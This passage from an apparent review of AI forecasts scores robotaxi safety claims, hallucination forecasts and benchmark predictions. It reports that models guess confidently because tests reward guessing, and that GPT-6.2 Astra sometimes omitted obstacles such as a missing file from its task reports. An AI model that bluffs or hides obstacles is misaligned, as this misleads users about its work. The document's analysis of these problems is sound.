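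Each new city also requires preparation. Before launching in Germany, Waymo planned to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Expansion has sped up since Brooks counted five cities at the end of 2025. In October 2026 alone, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Musk had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", but in July 2026 a Tesla vice president told analysts that regulation differed from city to city.

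A single crash can also end a programme. Uber stopped testing for months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and later sold its self-driving unit. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators thought the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise halted driverless service everywhere, and its parent company, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

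Nobody can say whether Cruise's overall crash rate was unusually high, because the company did not publish comparable mileage. IIHS researchers found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars serious enough for a person to have reported to the police. They thought the Cruise car was or might have been the main cause of nine of them, compared with ten out of 64 for Waymo.

Cruise's suspension led some sceptics to conclude too early that they had been right. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" and quoted Brooks's warning of a possible "AI winter". Six months later, Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone.

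The public may also hold driverless cars to a higher standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road-safety offices complained that people expect these cars to be "flawless" while accepting human drivers' record. None of the forecasts in the table allowed for this higher standard, although Uber's crash came too late for most forecasters to learn from it.

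### Waymo's crash rate

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes per million miles with Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same places. The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes and assume the human figures are exact, so the true uncertainty is greater.

| Outcome | Waymo | People | Reduction (95% interval) |
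|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

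The size of the reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. These are the numbers of crashes with any injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Car and pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Car and cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car, since this was usual in the IIHS study. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, so this part of the crash rate may be hard to reduce further.

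Waymo estimates the human rate from police reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For the any-injury figure, it also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that assumption, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction about 74%.

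### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo chose the method, so an independent check is valuable. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. This approach avoided having to estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

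They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Some of the more detailed results are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but that estimate came from only three crashes, and its interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

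The two studies disagree most about San Francisco. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles, the same as in the IIHS study. For San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is about 4.6 and the IIHS estimate is 1.27, probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems better suited to a taxi service, but it accounts for much of the 90% reduction the company reports in San Francisco. Waymo's current injury rate there, 0.67, would still be only about half the IIHS figure for human drivers.

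Critics also point out that the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving people actually do, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is reasonable, but the data therefore cannot establish whether Waymo is safer than a careful driver. A related objection is that human-driven cars are often older. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

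Another problem is that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody in them. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The results do not cover freeways or snow, and crash statistics miss some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a Verge article reposted by thevergetoday. Federal crash reports rarely include such delays.

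*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction has barely changed since then, although Waymo's mileage has increased 38-fold and it now drives in more cities with newer software. Waymo is very probably safer than the average human driver on the city streets where it operates.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Brooks counts at least seven crashes by October. That month, Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double it.

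The service grew much faster in 2026. By July Tesla had driven paying customers 2.5 million miles, 380,000 of them without an employee in the car. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the distance driven without an employee had passed a million miles by 3 September. On that day Tesla launched the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

In one week in mid-October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no employee on board. Waymo had averaged 406,000 miles a week there in the spring. Musk said the race "was never a real contest", but *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Tesla's best week nationally was 558,000 miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week.

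Tesla's safety record is much harder to judge than Waymo's. Cybercabs crashed eight times in the two months after the launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). That number alone is misleading. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph). The two crashes with reported injuries happened during tests with a driver at the wheel.

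*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the company's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its robotaxi mileage. That would be worrying if it continued, but a few minor crashes can change the rate a lot in a small fleet. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have a serious-injury crash about once every six million miles. Tesla's first million miles without an employee in the car could therefore have been free of such crashes even if the cars were several times as dangerous as human drivers.

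The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is looking into two other matters. On the day the Cybercab launched, it opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October it began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition relied on three video links, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate further.

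## Language models: forecasts that hallucination would be fixed

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected people to stop talking about them within two years, while the linguist Emily Bender called the problem unfixable. Hallucinations have since become uncommon in everyday chatbot answers, but no developer has eliminated them. On hard factual questions, many models still guess when they should decline to answer.

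### From "three months" to "This isn't fixable"

Suleyman made the forecast on the social network X. Crovitz recounts the replies in *AI gets accurate*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already offered to bet $25,000 and had received no answer. Marcus later reported that Suleyman defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still goes wrong 20% of the time. If so, the forecast sounded like one of elimination but set a fairly undemanding threshold.

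Crovitz found the proposed bet encouraging and predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. He helps run NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for its chatbot. NewsGuard's tests had found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard repeated false news stories 80 to 98% of the time.

In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalls that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months, then declined to bet $100,000.

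Altman made his forecast in June 2023, in reply to Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in Delhi who builds systems that invent recipes and was worried about hallucinated ingredients. Altman expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", which meant between December 2024 and June 2025, and said that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*).

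Bender disagreed, telling O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable". She argued that a language model only estimates which strings of words are likely, so when its output is correct, "that is by chance". She said developers might tune models to be right more often, but she expected the remaining errors to be obscure and harder for readers to notice. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made a milder version of the same point, saying that a system designed to predict the next word will get it wrong at "some rate".

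Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks that year that a language model's answers are less likely to be correct the longer they get. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that the field needed a different kind of system.

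In April 2024 Raza Habib, who ran the AI company Humanloop, gave the shortest deadline of any forecast that came with a full explanation. *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) reports his argument that a model's confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is true, until developers train the model on human preferences and spoil this. He concluded that developers only had to find a way to preserve something the model had already learned, and he thought they would do so "Within a year".

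In early 2025, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen published *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, which plotted the hallucination rates of 72 models against their release dates. The fitted line fell by three percentage points a year and, when extrapolated, reached zero in February 2027. A second line, based on the size of 62 models, reached zero at about the size he expected models to be in 2027. The agreement between the two lines is weak evidence, because newer models also tended to be bigger. Nielsen himself expected some errors to remain in rare cases, but thought they would be insignificant in most fields by 2027.

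### The betting markets

Bender's remark prompted a market on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. The market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, included her quote and the question "How true will this end up being?" Its creator would decide at the end of 2025 whether the problem had been fixed or still existed.

Traders complained that this was unclear, so the creator added two rules. The market would resolve "no" if he could copy somebody's prompt and get a hallucination. It would resolve "yes" if a reputable article reported a reduction of 95% or more. Both conditions could easily be met at once, and the creator didn't specify which model the reduction would be measured against. One trader pointed out that a developer can always reduce false answers by making the model decline more questions, though it would then also give fewer correct answers.

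A separate market had a deadline of the end of 2028, and its creator said he would judge complete products, including any web search. The forecasting site Metaculus posted a more precise question, *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). The baseline was GPT-4 at its launch, and the deadline was 30 June 2025.

| Date | Fixed by end of 2025 | Fixed by end of 2028 | Five times fewer by June 2025 |
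|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | 58% | – |
| December 2024 | – | – | 80% |
| June 2025 | 5% | – | 10% (final forecast) |
| November 2025 | 8% | – | – |
| December 2025 | 10% | 45% | – |
| February 2026 | – | 40% | – |

At one early point, traders on Manifold put the chance of a fix by the end of 2025 at about a third. By the market creator's first rule, the correct answer was clearly "no", since anybody could still find a prompt that produced a hallucination. Traders still gave a fix a 10% chance with about two weeks left, probably more because they were unsure about the rules than because they hoped for a late breakthrough. Confidence in a fix by 2028 also fell, although Manifold traders still thought it fairly likely in early 2026.

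The Metaculus question resolved "no", and the forecasters did badly. Six months before the deadline, they gave "yes" an 80% chance. Metaculus scores a forecast as 100 × (1 + log2 p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened, and averages this over the life of the question. A constant forecast of 50% scores zero. The group scored −85.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 72% "yes" for two years.

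### What counts as a hallucination?

Researchers use at least four measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

- **Closed-book questions.** The model answers short factual questions from memory, without searching the web. Testers usually pick questions that models find hard.
- **Everyday prompts.** The model responds to the kinds of requests people make, often with web search available, and a checker looks for false claims.
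- **Faithfulness to a given text.** The model summarises a document or answers questions about it. A statement the document doesn't support counts as an error even if it is true. Speech recognisers that add sentences and document readers that fill in smudged words fail in a similar way.
- **Invented citations.** The model refers to a book, article or court case that doesn't exist.

Closed-book results also depend on how the tester treats abstentions. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 50 wrong. Model B answers 60, gets 15 of them wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 40.

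| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 27% |

A ranking by accuracy puts A first, although it makes more than three times as many false statements. The last row measures how often a model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one, and A always does. That measure can also mislead. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gives a false answer to the other has a hallucination rate of 100%, though its users would rarely see a false answer.

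### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models have a minimum error rate on certain kinds of fact. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, so a model can't work them out the way it can work out a sum it has never seen. One of their examples is a post about somebody eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example of an arbitrary fact, the publication of *The Shining* in 1977.

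The proof starts from a statistical result associated with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In a large sample of facts, the share of entries that appear just once is roughly the chance that the next fact will be one missing from the sample. If 20% of the entries appear just once, that chance is also about 20%.

Now suppose a model is calibrated, which here means that it produces each kind of statement about as often as the statements occur in real text. About 20% of its statements of this type should then be facts missing from its training data. But it has no way to tell which of the unseen possibilities are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false. With a probability of at least 99%, the simplest version of the bound is:

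hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The bound is strong when there are millions of possible falsehoods for every truth. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The bound is therefore uninformative unless nearly every birthday appears only once.

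Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a better version that also covers prompts and abstentions:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

If a model is perfectly calibrated and trained on a billion examples, 20% of which are birthdays that appear only once, its error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 0.5%, or about 19%.

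This result comes from comparing writing with judging. Any language model can be used to judge whether statements are valid, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, minus some small corrections. For example, a model that has no information about a person's birthday will be wrong about half the time when judging equal numbers of true and false dates, but nearly always wrong if it names a date itself.

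The proofs are conservative because they assume error-free training data, while real data contain mistakes that models can repeat. Their other assumptions leave several ways to avoid hallucination.

| Assumption | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| No rule predicts the facts | Accurate arithmetic, spelling and other things that follow rules |
| Many of the facts appear only once in training | Accuracy about famous people and published books, which appear many times |
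| The model is calibrated | Further training that makes it avoid doubtful statements |
| The model relies on what it learned in training | Looking the fact up |

Kalai and Vempala warned that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Kalai and colleagues gave the counterexample of a program that has a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates but is nearly useless, so the practical question is how much usefulness a developer must give up to get close to zero hallucinations.

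Habib saw calibration as the solution, while in these proofs it is a cause, but the word refers to a different ability in each case. Habib meant that a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right, so the model can notice that it is only 30% sure and decline to answer. The proofs are about a model that keeps producing statements at their natural frequency, whatever its confidence in each one.

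The bound is more useful for comparing kinds of fact than for predicting an error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested it on trained models and found that the strength of the relationship varied greatly with model type, capacity and data.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a broader proof, by Xu and others, that no model can avoid hallucination for every possible input. The proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output, so "I don't know" is an error whenever an answer exists. People sometimes cite the proof as showing that nobody can ever eliminate hallucination, but it applies only to hallucination in this broad sense. It also doesn't imply that mismatches are common, so it has little bearing on forecasts about how often people will encounter them.

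### Why guessing pays

In the other half of their paper, Kalai and colleagues try to explain why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, when developers are trying to remove them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing an unknown birthday therefore gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

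They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise. When t is 50%, the penalty for a mistake is one point, and model A scores 0 while model B scores 30. When t is 90%, the penalty is nine points and the scores are −400 and −90, so both models would have scored higher by not answering at all. Model B scores higher than model A when the penalty is more than a seventh of a point.

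This part of the argument assumes that developers train their models to do well on these tests, so it isn't a theorem about real models. The assumption is plausible, since companies advertise the scores. But even if the tests were fixed, companies might still train their models to bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one.

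### Do errors pile up with length?

If e is fixed and mistakes are permanent, the chance of a correct answer under LeCun's formula falls quickly as the answer gets longer. With e at one in a thousand, the chance is 37% at 1,000 tokens and less than 1% at 5,000.

The picture changes if a model can notice a mistake and recover. Suppose that at each token an answer on the right track has a probability e of leaving it, and an answer on the wrong track has a probability r of returning. In a long answer, the chance of being on the right track settles at:

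r / (e + r)

If e is still one in a thousand and r is one in twenty, this is about 98%, however long the answer is. Even a fairly weak ability to recover prevents the collapse that LeCun predicted.

There is evidence that models do better when they write more. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Under LeCun's assumptions, the extra text should have made a wrong answer more likely. The experiment with planted errors by Sinha and colleagues is further evidence against those assumptions, since earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate.

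Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that writing one word at a time is the underlying cause of hallucination. People speak one word at a time too, and any method of producing whole documents can be restated as a method of choosing one word after another.

LeCun's arithmetic is still a useful warning about long answers that nobody checks. If 0.8% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, a report with 100 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one false claim. But as a forecast, the argument is **too vague to judge** on any of the four measures, because LeCun didn't say how large e was or how quickly it might fall. The stronger claim, that longer output must be less reliable, is wrong for tasks where the model can check its work.

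### Closed-book results, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in 2024. *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that OpenAI's o1 reasoning models declined to answer more often than its ordinary models. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might be using the extra reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. That made it reasonable to expect that better reasoning would also reduce hallucinations.

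OpenAI's next reasoning models, o4-mini and the larger o3, hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, the company's internal test of questions about people. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, about three times o1's rate. OpenAI released both models on 16 April 2025, exactly a year after Habib's forecast.

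One explanation is that the new models attempted more answers. SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) fit this explanation. The o4-mini model declined only 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong, which is 65% fewer wrong answers than o4-mini gave.

Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more questions, but it still often answered when it should have declined. When it did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 76% for o4-mini. By that measure, the hallucination rate fell by less than a third.

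Models have since become much more knowledgeable. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model got about 70% of questions right on both SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, and AA-Omniscience, a broader test of factual knowledge. On a multilingual test, it answered 12% of questions wrongly and said it was unsure about 55%. It responded honestly to 80% of questions that contained a false assumption, up from 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

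More knowledge hasn't reliably made models better at declining to answer when they don't know. Claude Fable 5, a public model from Anthropic, led AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and the overall index, which weighs knowledge against hallucination. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked only 15th on how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5, giving more right answers but also more wrong ones, and that its net score was slightly lower.

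Developers can evidently make a model more cautious or more willing to guess, and successive versions have moved in both directions. A trend fitted to the rate of false answers would have reflected these choices as well as technical progress.

### Everyday answers

Language models make false statements far less often in everyday answers than on tests built from hard questions. OpenAI estimates the everyday rate by having another AI model check answers to thousands of prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. The source is AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*.

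| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer false claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 made more false claims than GPT-5. About one in 17 of GPT-5.2's responses still contained a major error, a rate that is tolerable for planning a holiday but too high for choosing a dose of medicine.

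In May 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many errors remain.

Tests based on flagged conversations have two further problems. Some of the original errors happened by chance, so even an unchanged model would get some of the answers right on a second try. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the tests leave out the obscure ones Bender worried about. Both problems matter for the newest models because the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases flagged by users. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune in September 2026 that the card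 did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations.

A related problem arises when models that carry out tasks don't mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and a smaller related model did this more often in two tests. The omission can give the user as false an impression as an invented fact would.

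Web search helps a great deal with simple questions. OpenAI said in 2025 that some models got nearly 100% of SimpleQA right, almost certainly by searching, since the best scores without search were well below that. But products with access to current information can still misreport it. In August 2026 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that AI-written news timelines on the betting site Polymarket misrepresented real stories and referred to others that didn't exist (CJR, *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*, 2026).

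Models hallucinate least when they are given the relevant text. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on the leaderboard Nielsen used, which tests whether summaries stick to their source. Kalai and Vempala had seen no statistical reason for such errors to persist, because a program can compare each statement with the source and remove any that the source doesn't support.

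### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained made-up cases. The fine was widely publicized, but the practice continued. Legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about filings with AI hallucinations had more than 30 entries for May 2025 alone, according to Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). Observers thought the true number was much higher. That month, the *Chicago Sun-Times* also printed a summer reading list that attributed nonexistent books to real authors, and a US health department report cited studies that did not exist.

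The number of court cases involving false citations can't show whether models are getting better or worse. Suppose lawyers take 1,000 citations a month from chatbots and 30% are false, which makes 300 false citations. If they later take 100,000 a month and 1% are false, there will be 1,000. The count has more than tripled while the error rate has fallen by a factor of 30. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which raises the count further.

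Direct measurements are scarce. Nielsen cites a study in which 40% of the references from GPT-3.5 were false, compared with 29% from GPT-4. Invented citations should be one of the easier kinds of hallucination to remove. Published cases and articles usually appear many times in training data, so the proofs don't imply a high minimum error rate for them, and a program can look up each citation before showing it to the user. The court cases therefore partly reflect lawyers' failure to check citations.

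### How the forecasts did

The table scores the three main forecasts with deadlines. For Suleyman, it allows until the end of 2025.

| Forecast | Closed-book questions | Everyday prompts | Faithfulness to a text | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: "largely eliminated by 2025" | Not met | Met only on narrow terms | Met only on narrow terms | Not met |
| Altman: "much, much better" by mid-2025 | Not met | Too vague to judge | Met | Too vague to judge |
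| Habib: solved by April 2025 | Not met | Not met | Met only on narrow terms | Not met |

Suleyman's forecast was reasonably accurate for everyday prompts if he meant an error rate of up to 20%, since 7.3% of GPT-5's responses had a major error. But few people who read "largely eliminated" would have had a rate as high as 20% in mind. On closed-book questions, even the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong 26% of the time.

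Altman didn't put a number on "much, much better." If he meant at least a fivefold reduction, the Metaculus result counts against him. His prediction that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations was **not met** on any measure. The Axios article about chatbots "still making things up" came out almost exactly two years after his prediction.

Habib was right that models have useful information about their own uncertainty, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions suggest that developers can make some use of it. But he badly underestimated how long it would take to use it well. Hoffman's three-month forecast, as Marcus tells it, was **not met** on any measure. Crovitz's forecast that models would "begin to stop" inventing things in 2024 is **too vague to judge**, because almost any improvement would satisfy it.

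Bender's forecast has been **met** so far on all four measures if "fixable" means that hallucinations disappear completely. That is an easy test for a pessimist to pass, since one false statement is enough. Her explanation has held up less well, because a model whose everyday claims are more than 99% accurate isn't right by chance, and people can now rely on models for many tasks where doing so would have been reckless in 2023. She also predicted that the remaining errors would be harder to notice, which is difficult to check with tests that rely on users to report them.

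## Forecasts collected in advance and scored by fixed rules

Most of the forecasts described so far are known because somebody thought them worth quoting. Researchers have also asked many people the same questions about what AI would do by a set date, and scored all the answers. On tests of mathematics and general knowledge, these forecasters mostly expected AI to make more mistakes than it did, the opposite of what happened with self-driving cars. AI researchers had a mixed record at predicting when machines would match people at translation, transcription and answering questions.

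### Why famous predictions are a biased sample

Dostert's forecast about machine translation became famous, while Yngve's refusal to name a date did not. People remember a bold forecast that fails because it makes a good story, but they are less likely to remember a correct one, which soon sounds obvious, or a vague one, which can't be proved wrong.

Suppose people make 100 forecasts and 60 come true. If writers later quote half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, readers will see 20 failures and six successes. It will seem that 77% of the forecasts failed, when only 40% did.

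The bias can work in either direction, since sceptics collect missed deadlines and enthusiasts collect claims that machines would never do something. Collectors miss some forecasts for years, such as the cautious answers that speech researchers gave in 1997 and agreed not to publish.

A larger collection of forecasts helps only partly. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts. More than a third of the forecasters put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, which suggests that many people had picked a comfortable number of years rather than working out a date. But most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so the study provided little evidence about accuracy. It also included only published predictions that others had found.

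The score given to old predictions also depends heavily on who does the scoring. Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct. Armstrong split the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a scale from true to false. The volunteers, who had no reputation at stake, judged fewer than half of the statements about 2009 true or nearly true, and most of those about 2019 false. The lists were not identical, but much of the gap probably came from how generously Kurzweil and the volunteers interpreted vague wording.

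### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted what the best AI system would score on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other two involved recognising what happens in short videos and classifying pictures altered to fool the software.

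Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, gave the forecasts and results as accuracy. The table converts them to error rates.

| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 87.3% | 49.7% | Too many errors |
| MMLU | 42.9% | 32.5% | Too many errors |
| Videos | 27.0% | 24.7% | Slightly too many errors |
| Altered pictures | 29.6% | 33.4% | Too few errors |

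The best system in 2021 had an error rate of 93.1% on MATH. The forecasters expected that rate to fall by about six percentage points in a year, but it fell by 43. They didn't expect a system to solve half the problems until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that pace was fast.

The forecasters also gave a 90% interval for the score on each test. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside these intervals, and the other two fell inside. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the tests independent, the chance of two or more misses out of four would have been about 5%.

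The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline. The record-breaking system, Minerva, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% accuracy would have been too optimistic.

Small prizes (about $20 per person per question) and the Hypermind website's limit on how wide a range people could enter might explain some of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that did not face this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that accuracy on MATH would be above 50.3% in 2026. Accuracy reached that level four years earlier, in 2022.

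The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several sets of forecasts made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. By then the best error rates had fallen to 30.4% on MATH and 13.6% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecast of the error rates was slightly too low for MATH and slightly too high for MMLU, but both results fell well within the predicted range. The Metaculus crowd did a little better. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU again, with a July 2022 median that implied an error rate of 27.5%, twice the actual figure.

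A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites this experiment as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields) underestimated progress. But the first-year evidence about experts was only anecdotal, since it came from Steinhardt's informal conversations. When experts later wrote down numbers, they did fairly well.

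### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists for forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, and encouraged them to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

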